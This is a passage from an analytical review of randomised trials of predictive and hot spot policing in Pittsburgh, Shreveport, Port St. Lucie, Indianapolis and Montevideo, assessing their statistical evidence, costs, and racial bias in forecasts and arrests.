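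The forecasts might add a little to this bias. Control halves had always received extra patrols the week before, so the most recent data for them could make some cells look calmer than they were. The neural network might then have picked slightly less violent hot spots there than in the treatment halves. This effect is probably small, since the network learned from two years of data.

Carry-over can also make patrols look more effective than they were. An offender who sees police on the corner all week may wait until they have gone. Because the hot spots swapped between treatment and control every week, a crime postponed from a treatment week could easily fall in a control week, lowering one count and raising the other. Twelve postponed crimes would produce the whole difference of 24 even if the patrols prevented nothing. A crime that moved from a treatment hot spot to a control hot spot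 elsewhere in the zone would also add two to the difference.

Postponed crimes are unlikely to explain the whole result, because many serious assaults start with an argument and aren't planned. But even a few postponed robberies would noticeably inflate the estimate, and a trial with weekly alternation can't distinguish them from prevented ones.

Comparing violence on the first and last days of the control weeks would be a direct check. It should be low on Monday and rise later in the week if deterrence lingers, but high on Monday if offenders wait for patrols to leave. But the control hot spots had only about 14 violent crimes for each day of the week, so the check would detect only a strong pattern.

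### Foot patrol and car patrol

The most practical claim in the paper is that walking reduced violence and driving did not. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated the change in a hot spot's weekly violent crimes for each additional patrol of either type:

| | Chronic hot spots | Temporary hot spots |
|---|---|---|
| Each foot patrol | 0.0031 fewer (p < 0.001) | 0.0025 fewer (p = 0.001) |
| Each car patrol | 0.0002 more (p = 0.47) | 0.0006 more (p = 0.094) |

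The trial randomised which hot spots appeared on police maps, but officers chose how often to go and whether to get out of the car. They may have walked more on quiet shifts and driven more when many calls were waiting or after a shooting nearby. Violence would then be lower in weeks with more foot patrols even if walking had no effect.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have steered patrols towards or away from violent cells. To test this, they took the 464 cells that were hot spots at least once in each group and compared the number of patrols each cell received in its treatment weeks with the amount of violence in its control weeks. The correlations were almost zero (0.017 for foot patrols and −0.009 for car patrols), so they conclude that officers did not choose cells by their level of violence.

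The test offers only limited reassurance. The 464 cells had at most 1,872 control weeks in total, or about four each. With about one violent crime per cell every 20 weeks, most cells would have had none in their control weeks, whatever their real level of risk. A measure this noisy would show little correlation with anything. The test also compares cells over the whole year, so it would miss officers changing their habits from week to week as the workload or the level of violence changed.

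The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. A temporary hot spot in the control group averaged 0.016 violent crimes a week. If each foot patrol prevented 0.0025 violent crimes, six or seven patrols a week would eliminate violent crime there. No other trial suggests that patrol has so large an effect.

More driving through a hot spot was also associated with slightly more violence, more plausibly because officers drove more when violence was already rising than because driving increased it. Hot spots with many foot patrols also tended to have many car patrols (a correlation of 0.49), so their effects are hard to separate in the regression, and an error in one estimate pushes the other in the opposite direction. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues left car patrols out of the model, the estimate for foot patrols at temporary hot spots fell by about a third, to 0.0016.

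The margins of error are also too narrow here, because the real variation at chronic hot spots is about four times the variation assumed in the regression. Correcting for this would leave the foot patrol estimate well short of statistical significance at chronic hot spots and near the borderline at temporary ones.

Even if the difference between foot and car patrols is real, it may have more to do with how long the patrols lasted than with walking. Fitzpatrick and colleagues expected a foot patrol to last 15 minutes and a car patrol to last five, half of Koper's 10-minute threshold. Officers who stayed in a parked car in a hot spot for 15 minutes might have done as well as those who walked. The foot patrols also involved a parked police car, so they combined the two approaches.

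Previous trials of foot patrol had mixed results. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite two trials after Philadelphia's, in Kansas City, Missouri, and Newark, New Jersey, where full-time foot patrols in small areas also reduced serious violence. In Dayton, Ohio, two hours of foot patrol per shift produced no significant reduction. That was eight times Pittsburgh's goal of 15 minutes, which makes a large effect in Pittsburgh more surprising. *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* also found no clear effect from foot patrol.

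A police force could test the two methods properly by randomly choosing, each shift, which hot spots get a 15-minute foot patrol and which get a police car parked there for 15 minutes.

### Neighbouring cells, property crime and victims

Violent crime did not appear to move to neighbouring cells. Cells that touched a treatment hot spot had 0.0014 fewer violent crimes per week than expected (interval from 0.003 fewer to zero, p = 0.082), which Fitzpatrick and colleagues call weak evidence that the benefits spread. Unlike the results for foot and car patrol, this estimate depends only on whether the neighbouring hot spot was in treatment, not on how often officers went there.

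The estimated reduction per neighbouring cell is small, but it applies to many cells. A square cell has eight neighbours, so the 1,872 treated cell-weeks have up to about 15,000 neighbouring ones. Across them, the reduction would total about 21 crimes, nearly doubling the programme's benefit. But the cells around hot spots are probably more violent than average, so the regression probably understates the margin of error for them too. A correct interval might well include some displacement of crime into these cells.

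Elsewhere in the treatment halves, the change was close to zero (0.0001 fewer crimes per cell-week, p = 0.895). This result does not rule out displacement over longer distances. If all 24 crimes had moved to other parts of the treatment halves, the rate there would have risen by only about 0.00013 per cell-week, which is too small a change for the regression to detect.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues repeated the regressions for burglary, larceny and car theft and report that the patrols prevented property crime too. Property crime was about three times as common as serious violence in the hot spots, so it allows a more precise test. The result also fits the idea that a visible officer deters several kinds of offence. However, it comes from the same type of regression, so the standard errors need the same correction before anyone relies on it.

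The number of African-American and other non-white victims of serious violence was 39.7 per cent lower in the treatment hot spots than in the control ones. Violent crime as a whole fell by less, which suggests that white people benefited less or not at all. About 23 per cent of Pittsburgh's residents are African-American. If the result is real, the patrols most helped people who face more than their share of the city's violence, which is an argument for the programme that crime counts don't capture.

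The larger reduction for non-white victims is still a result for one subgroup in a trial with few crimes. One incident can have several victims, so a single shooting could change the number of victims by three or four. The larger reduction may reflect which hot spots had the biggest falls in crime rather than any difference in how patrols protected people.

### Costs, benefits and the end of the programme

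Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate that the patrols produced benefits worth 11.9 times their cost. They counted the 24 crimes as prevented, assigned each a cost based on its type, and calculated $3.41 million in avoided costs. The ratio implies that the programme cost about $287,000.

Officers delivered around 7,750 hours of patrol during the year, so the cost comes to $37 an hour. That is in the range of one officer's pay and leaves little for other expenses, such as building the forecasting models. The hot spot patrols replaced patrols of the officers' own choosing, and any crime those patrols would have prevented should be counted against the project. Carnegie Mellon University does not count it when it says the project cost the police nothing because officers used time when they had no other duties.

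The estimated benefit depends heavily on which crimes happened to fall. At the dollar values the paper assigns to crimes, $3.41 million corresponds to 20 fewer aggravated assaults, three fewer rapes, one fewer robbery and no difference in homicides. Economists usually put the cost of a homicide at several million dollars, so one more homicide in the treatment hot spots would have eliminated the estimated benefit, and one fewer would have at least doubled it.

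Robbery accounts for oddly little of the reduction. The city had 686 robberies and 682 aggravated assaults during the year, so a proportional reduction would have prevented about as many of each. Robbers also usually look for opportunities in public, where an officer should be able to deter them. With so few crimes the split could be chance, but it doesn't fit well with the theory behind the patrols.

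The ratio has the same wide margin of error as the crime counts. The interval from 49 crimes prevented to one extra crime gives a ratio from about 24 to slightly below zero. But preventing just two crimes, at an average of $142,000 each, would have covered the cost of the patrols. The calculation also leaves out property crime and any benefit in neighbouring cells.

Pittsburgh's ratio of benefits to costs is so high mainly because its researchers put a much higher value on each crime than analysts in the West Midlands did. Pittsburgh spent about $12,000 on patrols for every violent crime apparently prevented, and the West Midlands figures work out at a similar amount, about £13,000. But the West Midlands analysts valued a violent crime with injury at £16,900, so the benefits there exceeded the costs by less than a third. Part of the difference in values is justified, since aggravated assault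 and rape are more serious than most of the violence that the British force counted.

The project ended in December 2019, and the university stopped sharing data with the police. In June 2020, during the national protests over police violence, Mayor Bill Peduto suggested that hot spots might benefit from a social worker or an outreach team instead of "traditional policing", according to Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local government.

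## Other trials of patrols sent to forecast or short-lived hot spots

The Pittsburgh trial recorded only 25 violent crimes at temporary hot spots, too few to show whether patrols work there. It also did not compare its forecasts with a simpler map. Trials in four other cities help fill one or both of these gaps. In Shreveport and Montevideo, police who used forecasts did no measurably better than police who used ordinary crime maps. In Port St. Lucie, patrols at short-lived clusters of property crime had one of the largest effects in the field, but the analysts who counted the later crimes knew which clusters police had patrolled. The Indianapolis trial compared two kinds of forecast, and the evidence for its main result is weaker than the paper suggests.

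### Forecasts against ordinary crime maps in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used to send special patrols to clusters of property crime after they had formed. In 2012 they tried forecasting the clusters so that patrols could get there earlier. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the attempt for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The control districts also ran special patrols on overtime but sent them to clusters of recent crime, so the trial tested the forecasts rather than patrol itself.

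The police department built its own model, a logistic regression that estimated the probability that each 400-foot grid cell would have at least one burglary, theft or vehicle crime in the coming month. Three of the seven predictors were counts of property crime in the past six months, in the past 14 days and in the same month a year earlier. The other four were disorder calls, vandalism, juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole. Pittsburgh later left arrests out of its model.

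The maps showed a cell in orange if its forecast probability was 40 to 60 per cent, and in red if it was higher. These probabilities were far too high. When the department checked the model against the second half of 2011, only 25 per cent of red cells had a crime in a given month. A model that overstates every risk can still rank cells well. The coloured cells captured 48 per cent of property crime, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how much of the city they covered.

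The model was meant to find new hot spots, but it mostly found chronic ones. Analysts at first ran it several times a week, then switched to once a month because the maps changed so little. RAND researchers who rode along with officers heard them say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were.

Six of the city's 13 districts took part for 29 weeks, from June to December. The department grouped districts with similar levels of crime and randomly chose half of each group to use the forecasts. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the flagged cells, but the meetings never took place, and the districts went their own ways:

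| | Districts A and B | District C |
|---|---|---|
| Officers per car | Two | One |
| Answered other calls | No | Yes |
| Focus | Minor violations, and questions about property crime | Truancy and drugs |
| Officer hours | 4,062 (two districts) | 1,171 |

Officers in the three districts also patrolled less over time, working between 1,100 and 1,300 overtime hours a month until August, then about 400 a month. Illness, injuries and holidays reduced the numbers in districts A and B, while officers in district C preferred other overtime work, partly because few of the available cars had air conditioning.

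Compared with the same seven months of 2011, property crime fell by an average of 40 offences in each forecast district and 24 in each control district. The difference of 16 is about 5 per cent of the crime expected with ordinary maps. The 95 per cent interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from roughly 36 per cent less crime to 27 per cent more, and is probably too narrow because there were so few districts. RAND calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 per cent or more.

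Districts A and B had 35 per cent less crime than their matched controls over the first four months, a statistically significant difference. RAND treats this result as exploratory because it came from a search through many comparisons and because gaps as large had opened between the two groups in earlier years. The timing also makes it less likely that patrols caused the difference. Officer hours in districts A and B fell by almost 60 per cent between August and September, yet the gap was widest in September. It reversed in November and December, perhaps because the control districts had increased their patrols against thefts of holiday presents.

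Over the whole trial, the control districts used 15 per cent more officer hours than the forecast districts, so the two groups differed in the amount of patrol as well as in the map they used. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) rates the study "rigorous" and finds no evidence of an effect, which is fair, but the result doesn't rule one out. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which paid for the trial, wants later trials to give both groups the same patrols and to check how differently the two maps direct officers. That check should come first, because a trial can't find a difference between maps that mark mostly the same blocks.

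### Short-lived clusters in Port St. Lucie

The most direct test of patrol at temporary hot spots took place in Port St. Lucie, a Florida suburb of about 175,000 people. Police there waited for a cluster of property crimes to appear, rather than forecasting one, and responded within about a day. *Proactive Police Response in Property Crime Micro-time Hot Spots* (Santos and Santos, 2020) reports a randomised trial of that response, which ran from June 2013 to July 2015.

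Two crime analysts looked every day for clusters of residential burglary and theft from vehicles. A cluster needed at least two such crimes within 14 days and a radius of 0.2 miles, or three within 0.4 miles. When crimes met this rule, the analysts considered how the offender had got in, what was taken, the time of day, and barriers such as major roads before deciding whether the crimes belonged together.

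Normally an analyst would then send all officers a bulletin with a map. During the trial, the researchers first assigned each new cluster at random, and the analysts sent no bulletins for the control group. This produced 114 clusters with a police response and 103 without. Only the chief, two assistant chiefs, the two analysts and the two researchers knew about the trial. Patrol officers were following a routine that was already years old, so they had no reason to avoid the control clusters or to make a special effort at the others. Anyone else in the department spotted a cluster unaided only three times in two years, and the researchers excluded those three clusters.

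Officers drove through each treated cluster about five times a day, for 20 minutes at a time, over an average of 19 days. Each cluster therefore got about 100 minutes of patrol a day, nearly three times as much as Pittsburgh's hot spots. But a circle with a 0.4-mile radius covers half a square mile, more than 50 times the area of a Pittsburgh cell, so officers spent much less time on any one street. They spent about 80 per cent of their patrol time without encountering anything suspicious.

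The analysts followed every cluster for 90 days. The average number of further related crimes was:

| Days after the bulletin | Control | Police response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 1.89 | 0.39 | 79% fewer |
| 16 to 30 | 1.40 | 0.46 | 67% fewer |
| 31 to 60 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 17% fewer (not significant) |
| 61 to 90 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 11% more (not significant) |

Over the first 30 days, the response prevented an average of 2.4 crimes per cluster (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.8).

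In the control clusters, related crimes were more than five times as frequent in the first 15 days as they were two to three months later. If the clusters had been coincidences, crime there would have dropped to its background level straight away, as in the imaginary grid of cells with equal risk. The flare-ups were apparently real and lasted about a month, long enough for patrols to arrive in time. In the treated clusters, crime dropped almost at once to about the rate that the control clusters reached after two months. Taken at face value, these results mean that the response ended nearly every flare-up.

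The figures imply that 3,565 hours of police time prevented about 277 crimes, or one for every 13 hours. That would be far more efficient than Philadelphia's marked cars, which needed about 240 hours for each property crime they may have prevented.

The way the analysts counted later crimes casts doubt on the size of the effect. They relied on the same judgement they had used to identify the clusters, and they knew which clusters had received a response because they had withheld the other bulletins. For example, an analyst might have to decide whether a car break-in half a mile from a control cluster's first thefts, but close to a later one, belonged to the same series. An analyst who believed in the programme might be more inclined to count it without noticing. The same judgement could also exaggerate how long the control flare-ups lasted, since a theft soon after the others is easier to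 link to them than one two months later.

A count of every recorded burglary and theft from a vehicle within 0.4 miles would avoid the problem, but Santos and Santos do not give one. Their earlier, non-randomised studies of the same kind of response found reductions of nearly 20 per cent. Randomised trials usually find smaller effects than weaker designs, so the trial's result, about four times as large, is surprising.

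Santos and Santos attribute the larger effect partly to the control group. In most trials the control areas still get some patrol, but the control clusters here got no proactive response. They cite an experiment on London Underground platforms that had never been patrolled, which also found large effects. The lack of a proactive response may well explain part of the difference, but they did not measure how often officers drove through the control clusters on ordinary patrol.

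The response also involved more than patrol. Detectives visited known burglars, thieves and drug offenders who lived nearby, officers spoke to residents, and police made an average of 0.7 arrests per cluster. If one burglar is responsible for a whole series, a single arrest or visit could end it. The trial tested these measures together, so it can't show whether the marked cars alone would have had the same effect.

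Santos and Santos say the reductions held for two months after the patrols ended, meaning that crime did not rebound. This suggests that offenders were not simply waiting for police to leave. But from day 31 the treated clusters had about as much crime as the control clusters, so the finding does not show that deterrence lasted. It is therefore little help in deciding whether patrols in one week of the Pittsburgh trial affected the next. Crime also did not seem to move nearby. In the next 0.2 miles, the analysts linked seven crimes to the treated clusters and five to the controls.

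### Ranking places by harm in Indianapolis

Maps of crime counts leave out overdoses and car crashes, which police also deal with. *The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment* (Carter, Mohler and colleagues, 2021) tested a forecast that ranked places by the expected cost of several kinds of harm. The trial ran for 100 days in the summer of 2019.

The researchers used a self-exciting model, the same family as ETAS in Los Angeles, to forecast each type of event in each cell of a grid. They then combined the forecasts into one score:

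S = Σ cₘ λₘ

Here λₘ is the forecast rate of events of type m in the cell, and cₘ is the average cost of one such event to society. The costs came from earlier research and ranged from $3,523 for a larceny to $41,247 for a rape, with a robbery at $21,398 and a crash at $7,864. A cell with a forecast of 0.002 robberies in the next three hours would score $43 for robbery. A cell with a forecast of 0.006 crashes would score $47 and rank higher, so common, moderately costly events can dominate the map.

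The researchers paired the city's 78 patrol beats by past harm and randomly assigned one beat in each pair to the harm map. Officers in the other 39 beats got a map from the same kind of model, but this map ranked cells by expected assaults and robberies. Both maps showed three cells per beat and changed every three hours. Officers visited the cells when they had no calls. The trial had no group without forecast patrols.

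The two groups also worked differently. Officers with the crime map mostly patrolled by car (2,764 patrols, compared with 215 on foot). Officers with the harm map mostly parked where drivers could see them (2,227 times), but they also made 337 car patrols and 499 foot patrols and gave out leaflets about drug treatment. Any difference in results could come from the choice of places or from what officers did there.

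A typical visit lasted about ten minutes, and the average beat had fewer than one a day in either group. Officers visited a flagged cell in only about 3 per cent of the three-hour periods. That is a tiny dose, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not have detected a change across whole beats. Instead, they used a regression to estimate how harm in a cell changed with each visit during the same three hours. The interval for the harm map below is a recalculation from their standard errors, and treats the estimates for the two groups as independent:

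| | Change in harm per visit | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crime map | $50 more | $9 less to $110 more |
| Harm map | $39 less | $92 less to $15 more |
| Difference | $89 less | $169 less to $9 less |

Carter and colleagues conclude that patrols guided by the harm map reduced harm by $38.60 a visit, which they multiply to get $118,232 for the whole trial. But their p-value of 0.03 is for the $89 difference between the two maps. The $38.60 reduction has a p-value of about 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. More than half of the $89 difference comes from harm being higher when officers visited cells on the crime map, which doesn't show that patrols guided by the harm map reduced harm.

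A larger problem is that, as in Los Angeles, the researchers randomised the maps but not the visits, so associations between visits and crime can be misleading. In beats with the crime map, each visit was associated with about 62 per cent more property crime in the same three hours (p = 0.00005), the strongest association in the paper between visits and any type of harm. Patrols presumably did not cause more theft. Officers may have gone to busy places at busy times, or recorded more crimes because they were there. The same habits could make visits appear beneficial elsewhere.

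The evidence for a real effect is strongest for violent crime. Each visit with the harm map was associated with about 41 per cent fewer calls about violence, and the difference between the two maps was just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers tested four types of event, so one result at that level is not very surprising, even by chance. Crashes did not fall, although most visits were aimed at preventing them.

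It is also unclear how temporary these hot spots were. A list can change every three hours because risk really moves, because risk varies by time of day, or because several cells are almost tied for third place. The self-exciting model in Los Angeles mostly kept selecting the same blocks.

CEBCP rates the Indianapolis study "very rigorous" with "mixed effects". As with the Los Angeles trial, only the random assignment justifies the high rating. The paper discloses that Mohler was on PredPol's board.

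### PredPol against local analysts in Montevideo

Uruguay's interior ministry bought a licence for PredPol in late 2013, according to Eticas Foundation's *Uruguay’s Ministry of the Interior Invests in Predictive Policing*. Police in Montevideo, the capital, then took part in two randomised trials. One compared the software with the city's crime analysts, and the other tested a specially trained patrol force.

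In the comparison with analysts, about half of the city's 25 precincts used PredPol and the rest used the analysts' maps. According to *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), a slide presentation on the city's patrol strategy, PredPol marked ten places in each precinct and chose them again for every eight-hour shift. The analysts drew heat maps of past crime once a month and marked as many areas as they saw fit. Under both systems, patrol cars were to rotate between the places and spend 10 to 15 minutes in each.

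The trial found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups of precincts, and the two methods predicted crime equally well, according to the presentation. Because the software produced no measurable gain, the local analysts were the more cost-effective choice.

In Los Angeles, the algorithm predicted much more crime than the analysts did, who relied on the past week's crimes. The software had no advantage in Montevideo, perhaps because the monthly heat maps used there would have favoured chronic hot spots.

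The trial was too small to be conclusive. It could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations, even with a 10 per cent risk of a false positive. In the review by Braga and colleagues, the average effect of hot spot policing on violent crime is about 0.1 standard deviations. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, so it was very unlikely to detect the difference between two ways of choosing the hot spots.

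*Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* reports that police also had serious difficulty delivering the planned patrols, and a map can't affect crime if officers seldom patrol the places it marks.

The trial of the special force, which addressed that difficulty, took place in a single precinct, apparently the site of the June and July 2015 experiment described in the presentation. There, a random draw for each shift gave priority to five of PredPol's ten places. The specially trained officers spent 20 per cent more time at their assigned places than ordinary officers. During the shifts with the most crime, robberies were 30 per cent lower, and nearby areas also seemed to benefit. Other shifts had no clear reduction.

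A 30 per cent fall is a lot to expect from 20 per cent more patrol. The special officers may have used their time better, or the result for this subset of shifts may have been due to chance. Since the force differed in both its training and the amount of patrol, the trial can't separate their effects. The presentation's statement that crime fell significantly whenever police met their patrol targets is even weaker evidence, because police are more likely to meet their targets on quiet days.

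The presentation recommended a full-time patrol force with extra pay, and in April 2016 Montevideo launched one called PADO. Chainey, Serrano-Berthet and Veneri (2021) estimated that it reduced robberies by 23 per cent. They compared areas with and without the programme, but nobody had assigned the areas at random or set aside controls at the start.

### Which trials measured violence

The trials in Shreveport and Port St. Lucie measured only property crime. The Montevideo trial measured robbery, which counts as serious violence. The Indianapolis trial measured assault, robbery and rape, along with property crime, overdoses and crashes, but its violence category included simple assaults, which are much less serious than the crimes forecast in Pittsburgh.

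The large effect in Port St. Lucie may not carry over to violence. Someone trying car doors on quiet streets loses little by stopping when a patrol car keeps passing, but a person seeking revenge for a shooting may want one particular victim and can find him on another block. Short-lived clusters of violence are also harder to catch early. Analysts in Port St. Lucie could wait for two or three similar thefts before acting, but by the time a corner has had two or three shootings, much of the harm has been done.

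## Racial bias, arrests and residents' experience

The trials judged patrols mainly by the crimes they prevented, but patrols also affect the people who live in a hot spot. A forecast built on police records may send officers to a neighbourhood because police have watched it closely, even if it has no more crime than others. Officers may also stop or arrest people more readily in a place because it is marked as a hot spot.

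### How patrols can distort the records

Suppose that two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same number of drug offences. Nobody reports these offences, so police learn of one only when a patrol finds it. Most past patrols went to A, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in B. The force has ten patrols a week, and each finds one offence wherever it goes. If all ten go to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, the records change as follows:

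| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 week | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| After 5 weeks | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 10 weeks | 160 | 40 | 80% |

No patrol ever goes to B, so nothing corrects the mistake. Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records, six to A and four to B, would keep A's share at 60 per cent, so the error would stop growing but would not go away.

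The proportional rule also fails when there is a small real difference in crime between the areas. If A had 10 per cent more offences than B, each patrol in A might find 1.1 offences on average. A would then have 62 per cent of the first week's new records, and its share would keep rising towards 100 per cent, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that this kind of loop occurs in a similar model. It proposes adjusting the data before they reach the forecasting model. In the example, counting offences found per patrol would reveal the true rates. The paper also shows that reports from residents weaken the loop without removing it. If residents of A and B each reported 20 offences a week, the records would grow by 30 in A and 20 in B, so A's share would stay at 60 per cent instead of climbing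 to 80.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this problem in police data from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national drug-use survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

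Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011. A force following its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. To simulate the feedback loop, they assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime in the cells the algorithm targeted, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then assigned an increasingly high probability to crime being concentrated in those cells. Because the 20 per cent figure was assumed, the simulation shows that the feedback reinforces earlier targeting, but not how quickly this would happen.

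One objection is that people do not always commit drug offences near home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a US non-profit, replies in *HRDAG's FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than dealing, so home addresses are a reasonable guide. This is only partly convincing, since police also find drugs on people in streets and cars. But the group is right that the feedback loop does not depend on estimates based on home addresses, because it can distort even initially accurate records.

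A more serious limitation is that PredPol says it does not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. The simulation therefore shows what could happen if a force forecast drug crime, but it is weak evidence about PredPol's actual customers. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, later analysed real PredPol forecasts for 38 cities and counties and found that they fell more heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. The company had said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". The Markup's finding contradicts any suggestion that the forecasts affected all groups equally, but it can't show how much of the pattern came from biased records rather than real differences in crime.

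### Crimes that victims report

Forecasts of serious violence are less exposed to this loop, because victims and witnesses report most of the violence that police record. This was one reason Pittsburgh chose to forecast violence, though Fitzpatrick and colleagues call for more work on communities that are over- or under-represented in crime reports.

Many victims of violence never contact the police. According to US survey figures from 2018, 63 per cent of robberies, 61 per cent of aggravated assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults were reported. If the unreported crimes were spread evenly, a map of reported crime would still rank places correctly. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when they are spread unevenly.

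Researchers used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others. From the survey they simulated six years of crime, removed the unreported crimes, and trained a self-exciting model on the rest. Each simulated day, the model chose the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime.

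With data on every crime, the model predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. With reported crime only, it predicted 20 per cent of the correct number in Usaquén, where 13 per cent of victims reported, and 126 per cent in Kennedy, where 28 per cent did. At those rates, 100 crimes in Usaquén would produce 13 reports, while 50 crimes in Kennedy would produce 14. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims reported crimes, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

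A moving average had much the same problem. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because reports from a district can't show where its unreported crimes took place.

Reporting of serious violence probably varies less within American cities than in Bogotá. If it ranged from 50 to 75 per cent between neighbourhoods, recorded violence could differ by a factor of 1.5 between places with the same actual violence, compared with 2.5 in Bogotá. A chronic hot spot with 20 times the average violence would stay on the map in both cases. Temporary hot spots are easier to misrank because their violence is closer to average. Measuring each cell against its own usual level does not help, since a cell where people report half the violence will also show only half of any increase.

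It is also unclear which groups this bias would hurt. In American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults when victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. Neighbourhood disadvantage was linked to reporting of simple assault but not of robbery or aggravated assault. Uneven reporting could therefore bring too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods and too few to others.

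Newer work has not settled the matter. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates forecasts for Baltimore, assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood and ignores deterrence. Its authors think the bias could even reverse direction in a longer simulation. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to find areas whose records look unusual compared with those of similar areas. A city could use the method to decide where to survey victims, though it can't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

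Patrols can also change what residents report. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) found evidence of this in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, police there added burglary to the crimes that determined their PredPol map. The software kept producing the old map in the background, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri compared the old map's boxes from before the change, when officers had instructions to patrol them, with the boxes it produced afterwards.

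Calls about gunfire were higher by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes per shift when officers had the map, roughly double the usual number. People may be more willing to call when police are close, or officers may hear the shots themselves. The forecasts used these calls, so the increase could have started a feedback loop by moving those boxes up the ranking. However, serious violent and property crime fell by about three per 1,000 boxes, which would move the same boxes down. Patrols can therefore raise or lower a box's later ranking, depending on which crimes the model uses.

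### Arrests by race in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the Los Angeles trial to test whether police arrested different people when they followed the algorithm's map instead of a crime analyst's. The table adds up their arrest counts for the three divisions, with North Hollywood's adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days. The percentages are shares of the three groups' combined arrests.

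| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| **All arrests in the divisions** | | |
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |
| **Arrests inside the boxes** | | |
| Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two maps, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Across the divisions, the trial could reliably have detected a change of about two percentage points in the share of Black arrestees, but there were so few arrests inside the boxes that it could have missed a change of ten points there.

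Southwest division is a partial exception. Arrests of white people there were a third lower on algorithm days (73 compared with 110), while arrests of Black and Latino people were each about 4 per cent lower. Tested on its own, this difference has a p-value of about 0.02. But officers arrested six white people inside the boxes under each map, so the boxes do not explain the gap. A gap that large would also appear by chance in one of three divisions about one time in 20.

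The clearest change was in where arrests happened. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled with the algorithm's map, and 100 of the 157 additional arrests were of Black people. Officers may have made more arrests because they were in a marked box, or the algorithm may have chosen busier places where police would have made those arrests anyway. Counting arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not report that count.

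Brantingham and colleagues favour the second explanation because arrests per reported crime were no higher in the algorithm's boxes. But the crime counts behind this comparison look wrong. They include 1,937 crimes in Southwest's boxes, which cover 1.3 per cent of the division's area. That would be about 70 per cent of the crimes an average Los Angeles division records in 117 days. The counts may cover a longer period than the arrests. Dividing by recorded crime can also hide bias, because an arrest for a minor offence adds a crime to the records.

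Even with perfect data, the trial could show only whether one map led to a different racial mix of arrests than the other. If both maps sent officers to the same neighbourhoods too often, or if officers were equally biased under both, the comparison would show no difference. It also leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The published paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

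Jabri's study comes closer to measuring how patrols affect the people in a box, because it compares boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not. In and around the patrolled boxes, arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, also shifted towards Black people, but the evidence pointed to more arrests of Black people rather than fewer arrests of white people.

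These results are worrying but not conclusive. The map change was not random, the patrolled and unpatrolled periods fell in different seasons, and the police had no data on where officers went. Jabri adjusts for changes over time within each district, but arrests in a single box are so rare that a few arrests can change the racial comparison.

### What Pittsburgh's four arrests leave out

Pittsburgh's crime analysts counted four arrests during more than 24,000 hot spot patrols and in the 30 minutes after them. Two were for minor drug offences that officers witnessed, and two followed 911 calls about domestic disturbances.

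This is good evidence that the patrols did not bring a wave of arrests for minor offences, which fits the police bureau's policy against zero-tolerance enforcement. But four arrests are too few to draw any conclusions about race, and the arrest count doesn't measure how often officers stopped, searched, questioned or warned people. Pedestrian stops rose by 64 per cent in the Philadelphia foot patrol trial, for example. The count would also miss an arrest made the next day because of something an officer learned on patrol.

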